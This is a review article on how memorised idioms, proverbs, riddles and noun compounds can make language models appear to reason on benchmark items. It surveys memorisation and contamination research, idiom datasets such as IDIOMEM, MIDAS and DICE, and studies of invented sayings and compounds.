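# Memorised fixed expressions as a confound in tests of language-model reasoning

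## How a memorised phrase can pass for reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It first learns to do this from its pretraining corpus, a large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Researchers test the model with items whose answers are known. Many of these tests are meant to measure reasoning, for instance by asking for the meaning of a figure of speech or the solution to a riddle. The items are written in ordinary language, much of which consists of stock phrases. If a phrase appears often enough in the corpus, the model may memorise its usual continuation or explanation, and can then answer a question about the phrase correctly without reasoning.

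### One item, two routes

Suppose that in a test item, Tom loses his job and meets his future business partner in the queue at the employment office. He says, "Every cloud has a silver lining," and the question is what he means. The correct option is that something good came out of a bad event.

A solver can work out what "every cloud has a silver lining" means from its words and the story. A cloud is dark and unwelcome, silver is valuable, and the story describes a misfortune with a hidden benefit. But a solver may also have seen the proverb explained in a dictionary or on a page for language learners, and can then repeat that explanation without using the story. Both methods lead to the same option and the same mark. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses this proverb as an example of an idiom whose meaning a reader can partly infer, and contrasts it with "kick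 the bucket", where the words help so little that a solver has to know the phrase already.

A fixed expression is a sequence of words that recurs in the same or nearly the same form. Examples include pairs like "fish and chips", idioms, common compounds and whole riddles. Milburn, Vulchanova and colleagues (2026), in *Native speakers kick buckets, but learners kick doors*, cite estimates that multiword expressions make up between a third and a half of all language. A phrase has compositional meaning to the extent that its meaning follows from its words and the way they combine. *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* contrasts "ride the bike", which is compositional, with "bite the bullet", which has the same grammar but is not. Many phrases fall somewhere between. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024), in their survey *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*,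 describe the meaning of "climate change" as close to the sum of its parts and that of "silver bullet" as unrelated to them. Recall means producing an answer from a stored association with particular wording, without working it out from the parts or the context.

Recall is a confound in a test of reasoning because it can produce correct answers that the tester attributes to reasoning. Suppose a model could work out a share *r* of the items and could answer a share *m* by recall. If the two are independent, the recalled answers are right and the model makes no lucky guesses, its score is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*). A hypothetical score of 80% could then come from a model with *r* = 0.8 and *m* = 0, one with *r* = 0 and *m* = 0.8, or one with *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.6. If the tester reworded the items in a way that none of the three models had seen, so that *m* fell to zero, they would score 80%,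 0% and 50% respectively.

Clinicians have the same difficulty with people. They test abstract thinking by asking patients to explain proverbs. *Impairments in proverb interpretation following focal frontal lobe lesions* describes a version in which a clinician reads eight proverbs aloud and the patient explains each one. *The importance of being apt* (Roncero and de Almeida, 2014) reviews experiments that gave such tasks to people with Alzheimer's disease. In one experiment, patients explained proverbs accurately although their capacity for abstract thought was impaired. A later experiment found the same for familiar proverbs, but patients did badly with unfamiliar ones. A good explanation of a well-known proverb was therefore weak evidence of abstract thinking. However, familiarity had no effect when patients chose among four written answers, and in Roncero and de Almeida's own experiment,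 on metaphors, the quality of the comparison mattered more than how well known it was.

### Why repetition strengthens a continuation

The way models learn makes fixed expressions especially easy to store. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually follows becomes a little more probable in that context. The error is the token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

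In the training corpus, "she put the keys in her" may be followed by *bag*, *pocket*, *coat* or *hand*, so different occurrences raise the probability of different words. But "every cloud has a silver" is nearly always followed by *lining*, and training on these repeated examples brings the probability of *lining* close to one.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the corpus. It also rose with model size and prompt length. As a control, they ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which was trained on different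 text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Common phrases presumably appear in any large corpus, so comparing models trained on different texts will not filter them out.

Passages that recur in natural text may also be simple, which would make them easy to predict even without the repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by randomly choosing which passages, biographies and test items to insert into a training corpus, which to leave out, and how many times each inserted text would appear, from once to 256 times. Memorisation rose with the number of copies, but more slowly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so it depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Texts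 that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded from the final model, but a proverb is unlikely to fade because it recurs throughout training.

It is less settled how many copies of a sentence a model must see before the exposure can be detected. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) looked up the exact number of copies of sentences from novels in OLMo-2's published corpus, and tested whether average surprisal could tell those sentences from controls, most of which were the same sentences with one word changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.60 on the smallest OLMo-2 model, with no rise between 1 and 999 copies. It scored 0.83 for twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. Twelve lines is a small sample, and a thousand copies is not a universal threshold, since Wei and colleagues could detect four copies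 of a Wikipedia passage in one of their models. Still, Nik Khah's result suggests that exposure is easiest to detect for widely quoted sentences, which include well-known proverbs and riddles.

### Leaked items, familiar phrases and general knowledge

A model could have met three different things in training that would help it with the item about Tom.

| What helps | What the corpus contained | Does a search for copied text find it? | Does the help survive new wording? |
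|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked item | The whole question about Tom, with its answer | Usually, if the copy is exact | Sometimes |
| A familiar phrase | The proverb and its explanation, but never Tom's story | Rarely | No |
| General knowledge | Many texts in which losing a job is bad and finding a partner is good | No | Yes |

Contamination usually means that test items or close equivalents appear in the training data, and only the leaked item fits that definition. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) defines contamination as improper overlap between training and test data, and notes a continuing dispute over whether reworded copies count.

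The standard search for leaked test items misses short familiar phrases because it looks for longer strings. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts each test question into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and looks up every string in the corpus. It labels the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occur there and "clean" if fewer than 20% do. Against one large web corpus, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, were dirty, and most dirty items across the tests examined appeared together with the correct answer. But "every cloud has a silver lining" is only 31 characters long. Any 50-character string that contains it also contains 19 characters of the surrounding text, and the corpus will seldom have that exact combination, so Tom's item would be labelled clean.

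Searching for shorter strings would not solve this, since short strings match unrelated text. Xu and colleagues report that the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a stray line of dialogue. Deleting the flagged items also does not remove the influence of the overlaps that remain. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) criticises an earlier evaluation that dropped every item sharing a run of 13 words with the corpus, because accuracy was still sensitive to overlaps as small as one word. Such filters can also miss paraphrases of test questions, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found to be widespread.

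It is harder to draw the line between a familiar phrase and general knowledge. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, propose a measure that at first seems to help. For a document *x*, they take the average accuracy on *x* of models whose training data included it and subtract the average accuracy of models whose data did not:

mem(*x*) = E[accuracy on *x* | trained with *x*] − E[accuracy on *x* | trained without *x*]

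To estimate this, they trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. A templated notice about stock options, one of many near-copies, scored 0.04 because models that hadn't seen it had seen others like it. The measure therefore detects memory of a single document, such as a leaked test item. A proverb and the fact that people dislike losing their jobs would both score close to zero, so the measure cannot distinguish between them.

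Rewording a test item can help separate reasoning from recall of a memorised phrase. Suppose Tom says "even a burnt field grows mushrooms" instead of the proverb about the silver lining. This figure of speech is probably not in the model's training data, so the model can still use what it has learned about jobs and partners, but not a stored explanation of the proverb. People also need general knowledge to solve the item, and a test that tried to exclude it would have no content left.

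### When recall helps and when it hurts

A small change to a test item can make the memorised answer wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task called Memo Trap, in which the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". A model that completes the proverb as usual, with "fonder", fails. In two of the model families tested, OPT and PaLM, accuracy was above chance in the smallest models and below chance in the largest. Those models are several generations old, but the effect has persisted. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found that stronger memorisation of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on the original and lower accuracy on a version with the trick removed.

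Wei and colleagues saw something similar with test items they had deliberately leaked into models' training data. Some items came from WinoGrande, a test of paired sentences that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had not been trained on.

A low score on an altered item (a familiar item changed slightly so that its correct answer is different) is therefore also ambiguous. The model may be unable to work out the answer, or it may be able to but produce the stored one anyway. A novel combination, meaning known words put together in a way that is absent from the corpus or very rare in it, has no stored answer that could help or interfere.

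Recall is not a defect in itself, since people rely on it too. Milburn and colleagues review evidence that native speakers process idioms faster than comparable literal phrases, which early theories explained by treating an idiom as one long word that speakers retrieve whole. But later findings showed that speakers still understand "let off some heat" as a variant of "let off some steam", and that they use "kick the bucket" for a quick death rather than a slow one, because a kick is quick. Most current theories therefore combine retrieval with analysis of the separate words. In one of these theories, the listener interprets a phrase literally until they have heard enough to recognise the idiom, and then retrieves the stored meaning. The dispute is still open, and *The productive processing of formulaic sequences by second language learners in writing* notes the objection that speed alone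 does not prove whole storage.

Someone who hears "kick the bucket" and recalls that it means "die" has understood the phrase correctly. Miletić and Schulte im Walde likewise call reliance on memorised information desirable when the task is to produce a conventional phrase. Recall is a problem in a test only when the tester treats the score as evidence of something other than recall, such as the ability to interpret a new metaphor.

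### Two questions for every case

To interpret a score on items that contain fixed expressions, one has to know whether the wording was familiar to the model and whether the model performed as well when the wording was unfamiliar.

In a German proverb test described in *Irony and Proverb Comprehension in Schizophrenia*, for each of 32 proverbs, people first rate how often they have met it and then choose its meaning from four options. Researchers cannot rely on a model's own report of familiarity in the same way, so they count how often the phrase appears in the corpus or check whether the model can complete it. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) treats producing the correct last word as a sign of memory, because a solver who did not know "no pain, no gain" could end "no pain, no" with "medication".

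Testing whether a model reasons or relies on memory requires changing the item. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the results to expect from each kind of change. If an edit alters the meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while a model that relies on memory may keep the old one. If a paraphrase preserves the meaning, the model that reasons should still answer correctly, while the one that relies on memory may fail.

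Showing that a model relied on recall takes evidence both that its accuracy falls on new wording and that it had memorised the original phrase. Accuracy may fall simply because the new items are harder, or worse English. In Nik Khah's one-word edits, replacing an author's word with a near-synonym raised surprisal in more than nine pairs out of ten, and by about as much for sentences with a single copy in the corpus as for sentences with a hundred. The author's word fitted better whether or not the model had memorised the sentence. A fall in accuracy therefore points to recall only if it is larger for phrases the model had memorised than for phrases it had not. Familiarity with a phrase also proves little by itself, since a model may have memorised a proverb and still be able to work out what a new one means.

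## Idioms: completing a phrase and knowing what it means

A completion test, in which a model supplies the last word of an idiom, can show only that the model has memorised the wording. A child can finish "a stitch in time saves" without being able to explain it, and a language model may also complete an idiom correctly without being able to interpret it. A model may also be able to interpret an idiom without having memorised its exact wording.

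### Prompts that only memory can complete

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, set two conditions for treating a correct completion as good evidence of memory. First, the missing word must be the only correct continuation, whatever text surrounds the phrase. Second, this must depend on the whole phrase, so that removing or changing any part would make other continuations possible.

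They argue that "crying over spilt" meets both conditions. A model that had not memorised the idiom could continue with "wine", "water" or "juice", since all of them spill, so reliably predicting "milk" requires having memorised it. "It's raining cats and" also has a single correct ending, but it fails the second condition because a model could predict "dogs" from "cats" alone.

Haviv and colleagues gathered English idioms from three research datasets and a language-teaching website, then applied three filters:

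- They dropped idioms of fewer than four words, because a short opening such as "break a" can end in "promise" or "window" as well as "leg".
- They dropped idioms whose last word most of a panel of four small models could predict from a fragment of one to four words. This removed "go back to the drawing board".
- They dropped idioms whose last word was very similar in meaning to an earlier word, such as "boys will be boys".

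The filters removed 55.7% of the collection, mostly for length, and left 814 idioms, which make up the IDIOMEM dataset. The two sizes of GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word, completed 44.7% and 48.2% of these idioms. The two sizes of BERT, which fills in a blank, completed 28.3% and 37.5%. In both cases, the larger model completed more.

Haviv and colleagues also examined what happens inside the models during recall. Both are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each revising the numbers it receives from the layer below. The researchers converted the numbers after every layer into a provisional ranking of the whole vocabulary and tracked the word the model would finally predict. For memorised idioms they saw two phases. In the first, which they call candidate promotion, the word climbs to the top of the ranking (in GPT-2, from a position in the thousands) while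 its probability stays low. In the larger GPT-2 model the probability was still below 0.1 at layer 20. In the second, confidence boosting, the probability rises sharply and ends above 0.6 on average. For idioms the models failed to complete, and for ordinary text from Wikipedia, the phases were much less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2.

As a check, they disabled most of the feed-forward units in up to three neighbouring layers of the smaller GPT-2. Every layer contains these units, and earlier work had linked them to stored knowledge. Disabling them in the first layer changed the prediction for all 100 memorised idioms in the sample. Disabling them in the upper layers lowered the model's confidence but rarely changed the word. The upper-layer result is more informative, because damage to the first layer would probably upset any prediction. It fits the idea that the early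 layers retrieve the word and the later ones only raise the model's confidence in it. The same two phases appeared when GPT-2 correctly completed statements of fact, such as what a person's native language is.

A correct completion implies memory of the idiom, but, as Haviv and colleagues acknowledge, a failed one does not show that the model has no memory of it. The model may have stored the phrase too weakly for the right word to be its top prediction. The same caution applies to the version of the test that Fascendini and colleagues later used on whole riddles.

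### From the last word to the meaning

The completion test is useful for testing reasoning only if a model that can finish a saying also tends to know its meaning. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* assumes this on the grounds that a proverb is unlikely to appear in training data without any usage or explanation around it. Kim and colleagues could check this assumption because they had models both finish idioms and choose their meanings.

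The MIDAS dataset contains 64,660 idioms, including proverbs and slang, in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Each comes with a meaning from a dictionary or similar source. For every question, a program chose four wrong options from the meanings of other idioms: two that resembled the idiom's wording and two that resembled its true meaning. It skipped the closest 1% of candidates in case any were also correct. The model answered each question three times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and got credit only if all three answers were right. Random guessing would achieve this on about one question in 125.

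For the last-word test, Kim and colleagues used filters like those of Haviv and colleagues. They also removed idioms that share an opening, such as "back in the day" and "back in the game". For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this left 2,114 of 9,766 English idioms, or about a fifth. They labelled an idiom "memorised" if the model produced the start of the missing word, and compared equal numbers of memorised and unmemorised idioms. The table shows some of the results.

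| Model | Language | Correct on memorised idioms | Correct on unmemorised idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | Turkish | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | English | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Turkish | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | Korean | 60.1% | 46.6% |

Models chose the right meaning more often for memorised idioms than for others in all 24 combinations of four models and six languages. The differences ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points, and all were statistically significant. So the assumption holds as a tendency, but completing an idiom is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what it means. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for nine in ten of the English idioms it could not finish, and Qwen2.5 chose the wrong meaning for nearly half of the Turkish idioms it could finish.

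Models may score highly on unmemorised idioms for several reasons. The completion test is limited, so the model may have memorised some of these idioms after all. It may have learned an explanation of the idiom without the exact wording, or worked out the meaning from the words. It may also have ruled out the wrong options because it knew which idioms they belonged to. Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with reasoning, which is plausible, but a correct choice among five options does not show how the model reached it.

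### Does memory cause the difference?

The 6-point gap for GPT-4o in English may not be due to memory alone. Kim and colleagues balanced the two groups of idioms only for size and did not assign idioms to them at random, so the groups probably differ in other ways. Unmemorised idioms are likely to be rarer, and they may also be more opaque, meaning that their words give less of a clue to what they mean. *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (2025) describes how psychologists measure these properties by asking raters to estimate how often they have come across an idiom and how much its component words contribute to its meaning.

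If the unmemorised idioms are rarer, the model has probably seen fewer explanations of them, so the gap could still come from recall of explanations rather than of wording. If they are more opaque, they would be harder even for a solver who had never seen any of the idioms, and the gap would be weak evidence about memory. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need idioms that are equally opaque and whose frequency in the training corpus is known.

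MIDAS offers some evidence on opacity. Kim and colleagues showed each model an idiom with its meaning and had it rate, from 1 to 5, how far the meaning could be inferred from the words. Models gave higher ratings to idioms they had answered correctly. GPT-4o's English ratings, for example, averaged 2.69 for correct answers and 2.09 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason from the component words. But this may be circular, because a model that already associates a phrase with its meaning may rate the connection as more obvious. Ratings from people who didn't know the idioms would be better evidence.

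Another problem is that Kim and colleagues used different rules for open and closed models when deciding whether an idiom was memorised. For the open models, Qwen2.5 and Aya-Expanse, they could read the internal probabilities, and an idiom passed if the right word was among the five most probable continuations. For the closed models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which they used through an online service, they ran the prompt five times at the setting that makes a model favour its most probable word, and an idiom passed if any of the five outputs was right. If "lining" were a model's fourth choice after "every cloud has a silver", the proverb would count as memorised under the first rule but would almost certainly fail under the second. Kim and colleagues report that Aya-Expanse had memorised 80% of its English idioms and GPT-4o only 67%, and suggest that larger models may not memorise more idioms.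 The different rules alone could produce that difference. They also make it unsafe to compare the accuracy gaps of the open models with those of the closed ones.

The effect of adding context is better evidence that models do more than recall. When Kim and colleagues included a sentence that used the idiom, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 92.4% in Korean and from 71.2% to 90.7% in Turkish. In English, where it had less room to improve, it rose from 91.5% to 95.2%. A sentence could help by letting the model infer the idiom's meaning. But the sentences came from existing dictionaries and websites, so the model may have seen some in training, and a familiar sentence could also prompt recall.

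The effect of written reasoning was less consistent. Instructing Qwen2.5 to think step by step raised its accuracy in Korean and Turkish but lowered it in the other four languages. QwQ-32B, a version of the model trained to reason at length, did better in all six languages with its reasoning switched on.

### When the familiar meaning is wrong

In MIDAS the conventional meaning is always the correct answer, so recall can only help. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, built a test in which recall can mislead. The model has to decide whether a phrase is figurative or literal in each sentence. For example, "against the grain" is figurative when a person who gives in out of duty feels that it goes against the grain, and literal when a carpenter warns you not to sand wood against the grain.

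Earlier datasets often changed the phrase when it was literal, for example to "kicked the tin bucket", which revealed the answer. DICE keeps the phrase in the same grammatical form in both uses. Its figurative sentences came from existing collections. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and trained linguists rejected any that could still be read figuratively. The dataset has 2,066 sentences covering 402 idioms, and half of the sentences are literal. The figurative sentences are nearly twice as long on average, which a model could use as a cue, but doing so would raise its score.

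GPT-4o labelled 84.3% of the sentences correctly. Mi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which credits an idiom only if the model labels every sentence containing it correctly, and GPT-4o scored 48.6% on it. They see the drop as evidence that models fail to use context effectively, but much of it follows from requiring several correct labels per idiom. The dataset has about five sentences per idiom, and a model that labelled each one correctly with probability 0.843, independently of the rest, would get all five right about 43% of the time (0.843⁵), slightly less often than GPT-4o did.

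Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, labelled all the figurative sentences correctly for 93% of idioms but all the literal ones for only 25%. The presence of an idiom seems to have prompted it to answer "figurative". GPT-4o (69% and 71%) and the largest Llama 3.1 model (79% and 80%) showed no such preference.

Mi and colleagues estimated idiom frequency from a web corpus of 52 billion words and found that, as frequency rose, models tended to get better at recognising literal uses and worse at recognising figurative ones. This is the opposite of what one might expect if memory of the usual meaning caused the errors on literal sentences. For 9 of the 13 models, frequency had no consistent relation to overall accuracy. A possible reason for these results is that a count of the phrase includes its literal uses. "Against the grain", for example, may be common partly because people use it literally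 when writing about carpentry, and the model will then have learned both senses.

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers wrote sentences for each idiom, including a literal use where possible, and revised short dialogues that GPT-5 had drafted. The models chose among the idiom's figurative meaning, its literal meaning, a wrong figurative meaning and a wrong literal meaning.

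Almheiri and colleagues also tried to separate recall from the use of context. In their memorisation condition, the model gets the idiom alone and has to identify its figurative meaning. In their reasoning condition, it gets the idiom in context and its meaning in English.

| Condition | Languages | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom alone | All 18 | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Context and English meaning supplied | All 18 | 96.4% | 98.0% |
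| Figurative use in context | Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Literal use in context | Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 35.2% | 40.2% |

The first two rows separate the abilities less cleanly than their names suggest. A model shown only the idiom can still work out a meaning from its words. If it is also given the English meaning, it only has to match that meaning to one of the options, so it can score 98% without inferring anything from the context. The second row mainly shows that these models rarely fail when given the idiom's meaning.

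The contrast between figurative and literal uses is much larger. When Almheiri and colleagues gave the models an idiom without context and both its meanings to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the figurative meaning by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference. It was the most accurate of the nine models on literal uses but considerably less accurate on figurative ones. This is the pattern to expect if a stored meaning competes with the context.

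The test itself may cause part of the literal deficit. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, and they warn that the literal option does not always suit the separate sentence, especially in Japanese. But native speakers averaged 94% in the same format on a sample from nine languages, while the best commercial model for each language averaged 81%. In Russian the scores were 99% and 65%. Poor options cannot explain a gap of that size if people find the questions easy.

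Almheiri and colleagues tried to separate recall from reasoning inside two small models, but the results were less conclusive. They averaged the difference in internal activity between prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for recall, then added or subtracted a little of it while the model ran. Shifting the activity in either direction raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and shifting it towards recall often helped slightly more. They reported results for the best layer for each language and task, and choosing layers this way could produce small gains by chance.

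### Idioms that do not exist

A model cannot recall the meaning of an invented idiom, but it may still treat the phrase as established. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, tested this in Persian with 200 fabricated idioms and proverbs. They made some by changing one word of a real proverb, such as replacing "moon" with "sun" in "the moon will not stay behind the clouds". They made others by reversing a proverb's meaning, for example by saying that a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy. GPT-4o drafted the rest, either by imitating the structure of Persian proverbs or by using figures and customs that often appear in them, and native speakers checked that none was in use.

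The researchers asked six models about each fake idiom in two ways, once asking whether the expression was real and once whether it was fake. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 21.5% of the fakes under one wording and 7.5% under the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 78.5% and 45%, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% and 3.5%. DeepSeek-V3's results are consistent with a tendency to give the same one-word answer to both questions, whatever the expression. This part of the test contains no genuine idioms, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and a low error rate doesn't establish that it can tell real idioms from fakes. The high error rates do show that those models' answers about whether a phrase exists are unreliable.

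Hosseini and colleagues also reversed the usual task by giving models the meanings of 200 real Persian idioms and asking for an idiom to match each one. GPT-4.1 produced a suitable idiom 60.5% of the time. In 19% of cases it gave a real idiom with the wrong meaning, and in 20.5% it gave a literal phrase or an idiom that does not exist. This task is harder than choosing a meaning from a list because the model has to retrieve the exact conventional wording, which it cannot work out by reasoning about the meaning.

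Accepting an invented idiom as real is a different failure from misinterpreting it. In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison made up a phrase and typed "A swan won't prevent a hurricane meaning" into Google. Google's AI-generated summary gave its meaning as someone harmless or well-intentioned being unable to stop a large, destructive event. That reading is sensible, and a person who had to guess might well offer the same one, but the summary wrongly presented it as the meaning of an existing saying. The interpretation is a small piece of evidence that a model can interpret a figurative phrase it has not memorised.

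*Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports a more deliberate version of this experiment, using ten expressions invented by one of its authors, such as "to wink at Pringles", meaning to indulge briefly in something frivolous. The prompt defined each expression, and the models had to interpret it in new sentences and grammatical forms. They interpreted all ten correctly. The test was small and exploratory, and supplying the definition removed the hardest step, but the models could not have learned these expressions from their training data.

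### New sayings against rare ones

A fairer comparison would use new and existing expressions that are equally hard for people. Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Reasoning or Memorization*, using *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings in which the speaker gives a riddle-like first part and the listener supplies the second. One of the best known begins "Confucius moves house". The literal answer is "nothing but books", since he is a scholar, but "book" sounds like "lose" in Chinese, so the intended meaning is "nothing but losing". A listener who does not know the saying has to work out the literal answer from the scene, then use the pun to reach the intended meaning.

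Linguistics students wrote new sayings of this type, and the researchers kept 243. They compared these with existing dictionary sayings that native speakers had rated as unfamiliar. Each question gave the first part of a saying and four possible answers. The researchers tested the leading models in February and March 2026. More than 100 native speakers took the same test.

| Solver | Existing, unfamiliar to people | Newly written | Difference in points |
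|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% | 30.9 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 92.4% | 71.1% | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 72.3% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 |

People found the new sayings barely harder than the unfamiliar old ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the 31-point fall. MIDAS lacks this control. DeepSeek-V3.2 had probably memorised many sayings that are obscure to Chinese speakers, and without memorisation it performed about as well as those speakers. The six leading Chinese models lost 23.6 points on average, and the six American ones lost 5.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models were trained on more Chinese text, though they note that the two groups also differ in scale and openness.

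The amount of text the models wrote while answering supports the same conclusion. The Chinese models used about 41% more tokens on new sayings than on unfamiliar old ones, while the American models used only 2% more. The difference suggests that the Chinese models already had answers for the old sayings but had to search for answers to the new ones.

These results also show why an idiom's familiarity to people is a poor guide to whether a model has memorised it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that models can probably store a much wider range of set phrases than any person, and that they sometimes memorise a text after only a few exposures. A tester who picks idioms that most people have never heard may therefore still pick ones the model has memorised.

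Hu and colleagues describe the difference between a model's scores on old and new sayings as a lower bound on memorisation, because a model that has memorised the old sayings and can also solve new ones will show no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have memorised as many rare sayings as DeepSeek-V3.2. Its score on the new ones shows that it can answer correctly without having memorised the saying, at least when it has four answers to choose from.

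However, the students based most of their drafts of the new sayings on existing ones and reused the same pair of similar-sounding words. In one old saying, a nephew lights the way for his uncle with a lantern, and the pun is on the words for "uncle" and "old". In the new version, the nephew guards his uncle with a shield, and the pun is the same. A model that remembered the original would already know the pun, which is the hardest step, so recall may have contributed to some of the successes on new sayings.

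## Noun compounds: from chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile

A noun compound is a phrase of two or more nouns whose relation the reader has to infer. Olive oil comes from olives, but baby oil is for babies. In English the last noun is usually the head, which names the kind of thing, and the noun before it is the modifier. Researchers test whether a model understands a compound by asking for a paraphrase that makes the relation explicit, such as "chocolate shaped like a bunny" for "chocolate bunny".

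The pretraining corpus probably contains many recipes, labels and dictionary entries that explain olive oil, so a model can paraphrase it from memory. The corpus may contain no explanation of "chocolate crocodile", but anyone who knows about chocolate bunnies can guess what one is. Compounds are therefore easier to work with than idioms, because a tester can find or invent rare ones that people still understand.

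### Existing compounds and rare ones

Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, gave existing and new noun compounds to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They took the existing compounds from SemEval-2013, a competition for language-processing systems, but had to clean the data first. Thirty-two compounds were in both the training set and the test set, so a system could have answered those from memory. Some of the reference paraphrases written by crowd workers were wrong. One described rubber gloves as made "to get away from rubber", perhaps because the worker had misread the word as "robber". Others, such as "drawing of chalk", were too vague. After removing these and adding variants of the good paraphrases, they had 110 compounds for testing.

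Coil and Shwartz gave GPT-3 ten worked examples and then asked it for the meaning of each compound. Three crowd workers judged each paraphrase, and a majority accepted 95.6% of GPT-3's paraphrases but only 65.4% of those from T5, which Coil and Shwartz had trained on the task. Automatic scores based on similarity to the reference paraphrases nevertheless favoured T5, because it had learned the style of the references.

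For the rare compounds, the researchers started with noun pairs that appear in a Google corpus only after 2000. They kept the 500 least frequent in C4, a large public collection of web text. After filtering out names and misspellings, they chose by hand 83 that they could interpret themselves. They added 22 compounds from Twitter posts, each with at most 250 occurrences in C4. Some of the 105 compounds may therefore be uncommon rather than new, and GPT-3's training data could have included explanations of a few of them.

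GPT-3 scored 83.8% on the rare compounds, 12 points lower than on existing ones, and crowd workers' paraphrases of the rare compounds scored 73.3%. GPT-3 may have scored lower because it could not rely on recall, but the rare compounds may also be harder to interpret. Coil and Shwartz give no human score for the existing compounds, so it is unclear whether people's scores fall by as much. Hu and colleagues could make that comparison for Chinese sayings.

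The human score is also a weak standard. Coil and Shwartz point out that crowd workers earn more by working fast, and that a worker who has already spent a long time on a compound has a reason to submit any answer. They also found that the judges had rejected some reasonable human paraphrases. GPT-3's lead, equivalent to 11 compounds out of 105, does not show that the model interpreted new compounds better than a careful person would.

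### Searching the answers for copied text

To estimate how much GPT-3 was copying, Coil and Shwartz searched for its wording in C4. They cut each paraphrase into runs of three, four and five consecutive words (n-grams) and looked up how often each one occurred. They did this separately for the paraphrases that the judges had accepted and the ones that the judges had rejected.

Coil and Shwartz describe the overlap with C4 as 34–94%. The values on their chart, however, show that this is the range for n-grams that did *not* occur in C4. The share that occurred at least once ran from 6% to 66%:

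| Length of n-gram | Existing, correct | Existing, wrong | Rare, correct | Rare, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 58% | 54% | 53% | 66% |
| 4 words | 35% | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| 5 words | 11% | 6% | 12% | 24% |

Correct paraphrases overlapped with C4 more than wrong ones did for existing compounds, but less for rare ones. One of GPT-3's wrong answers illustrates why. It described a chocolate crocodile as a large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa, ignoring the chocolate. Coil and Shwartz compare this to a student who does not know the answer and writes down everything they have memorised about the topic.

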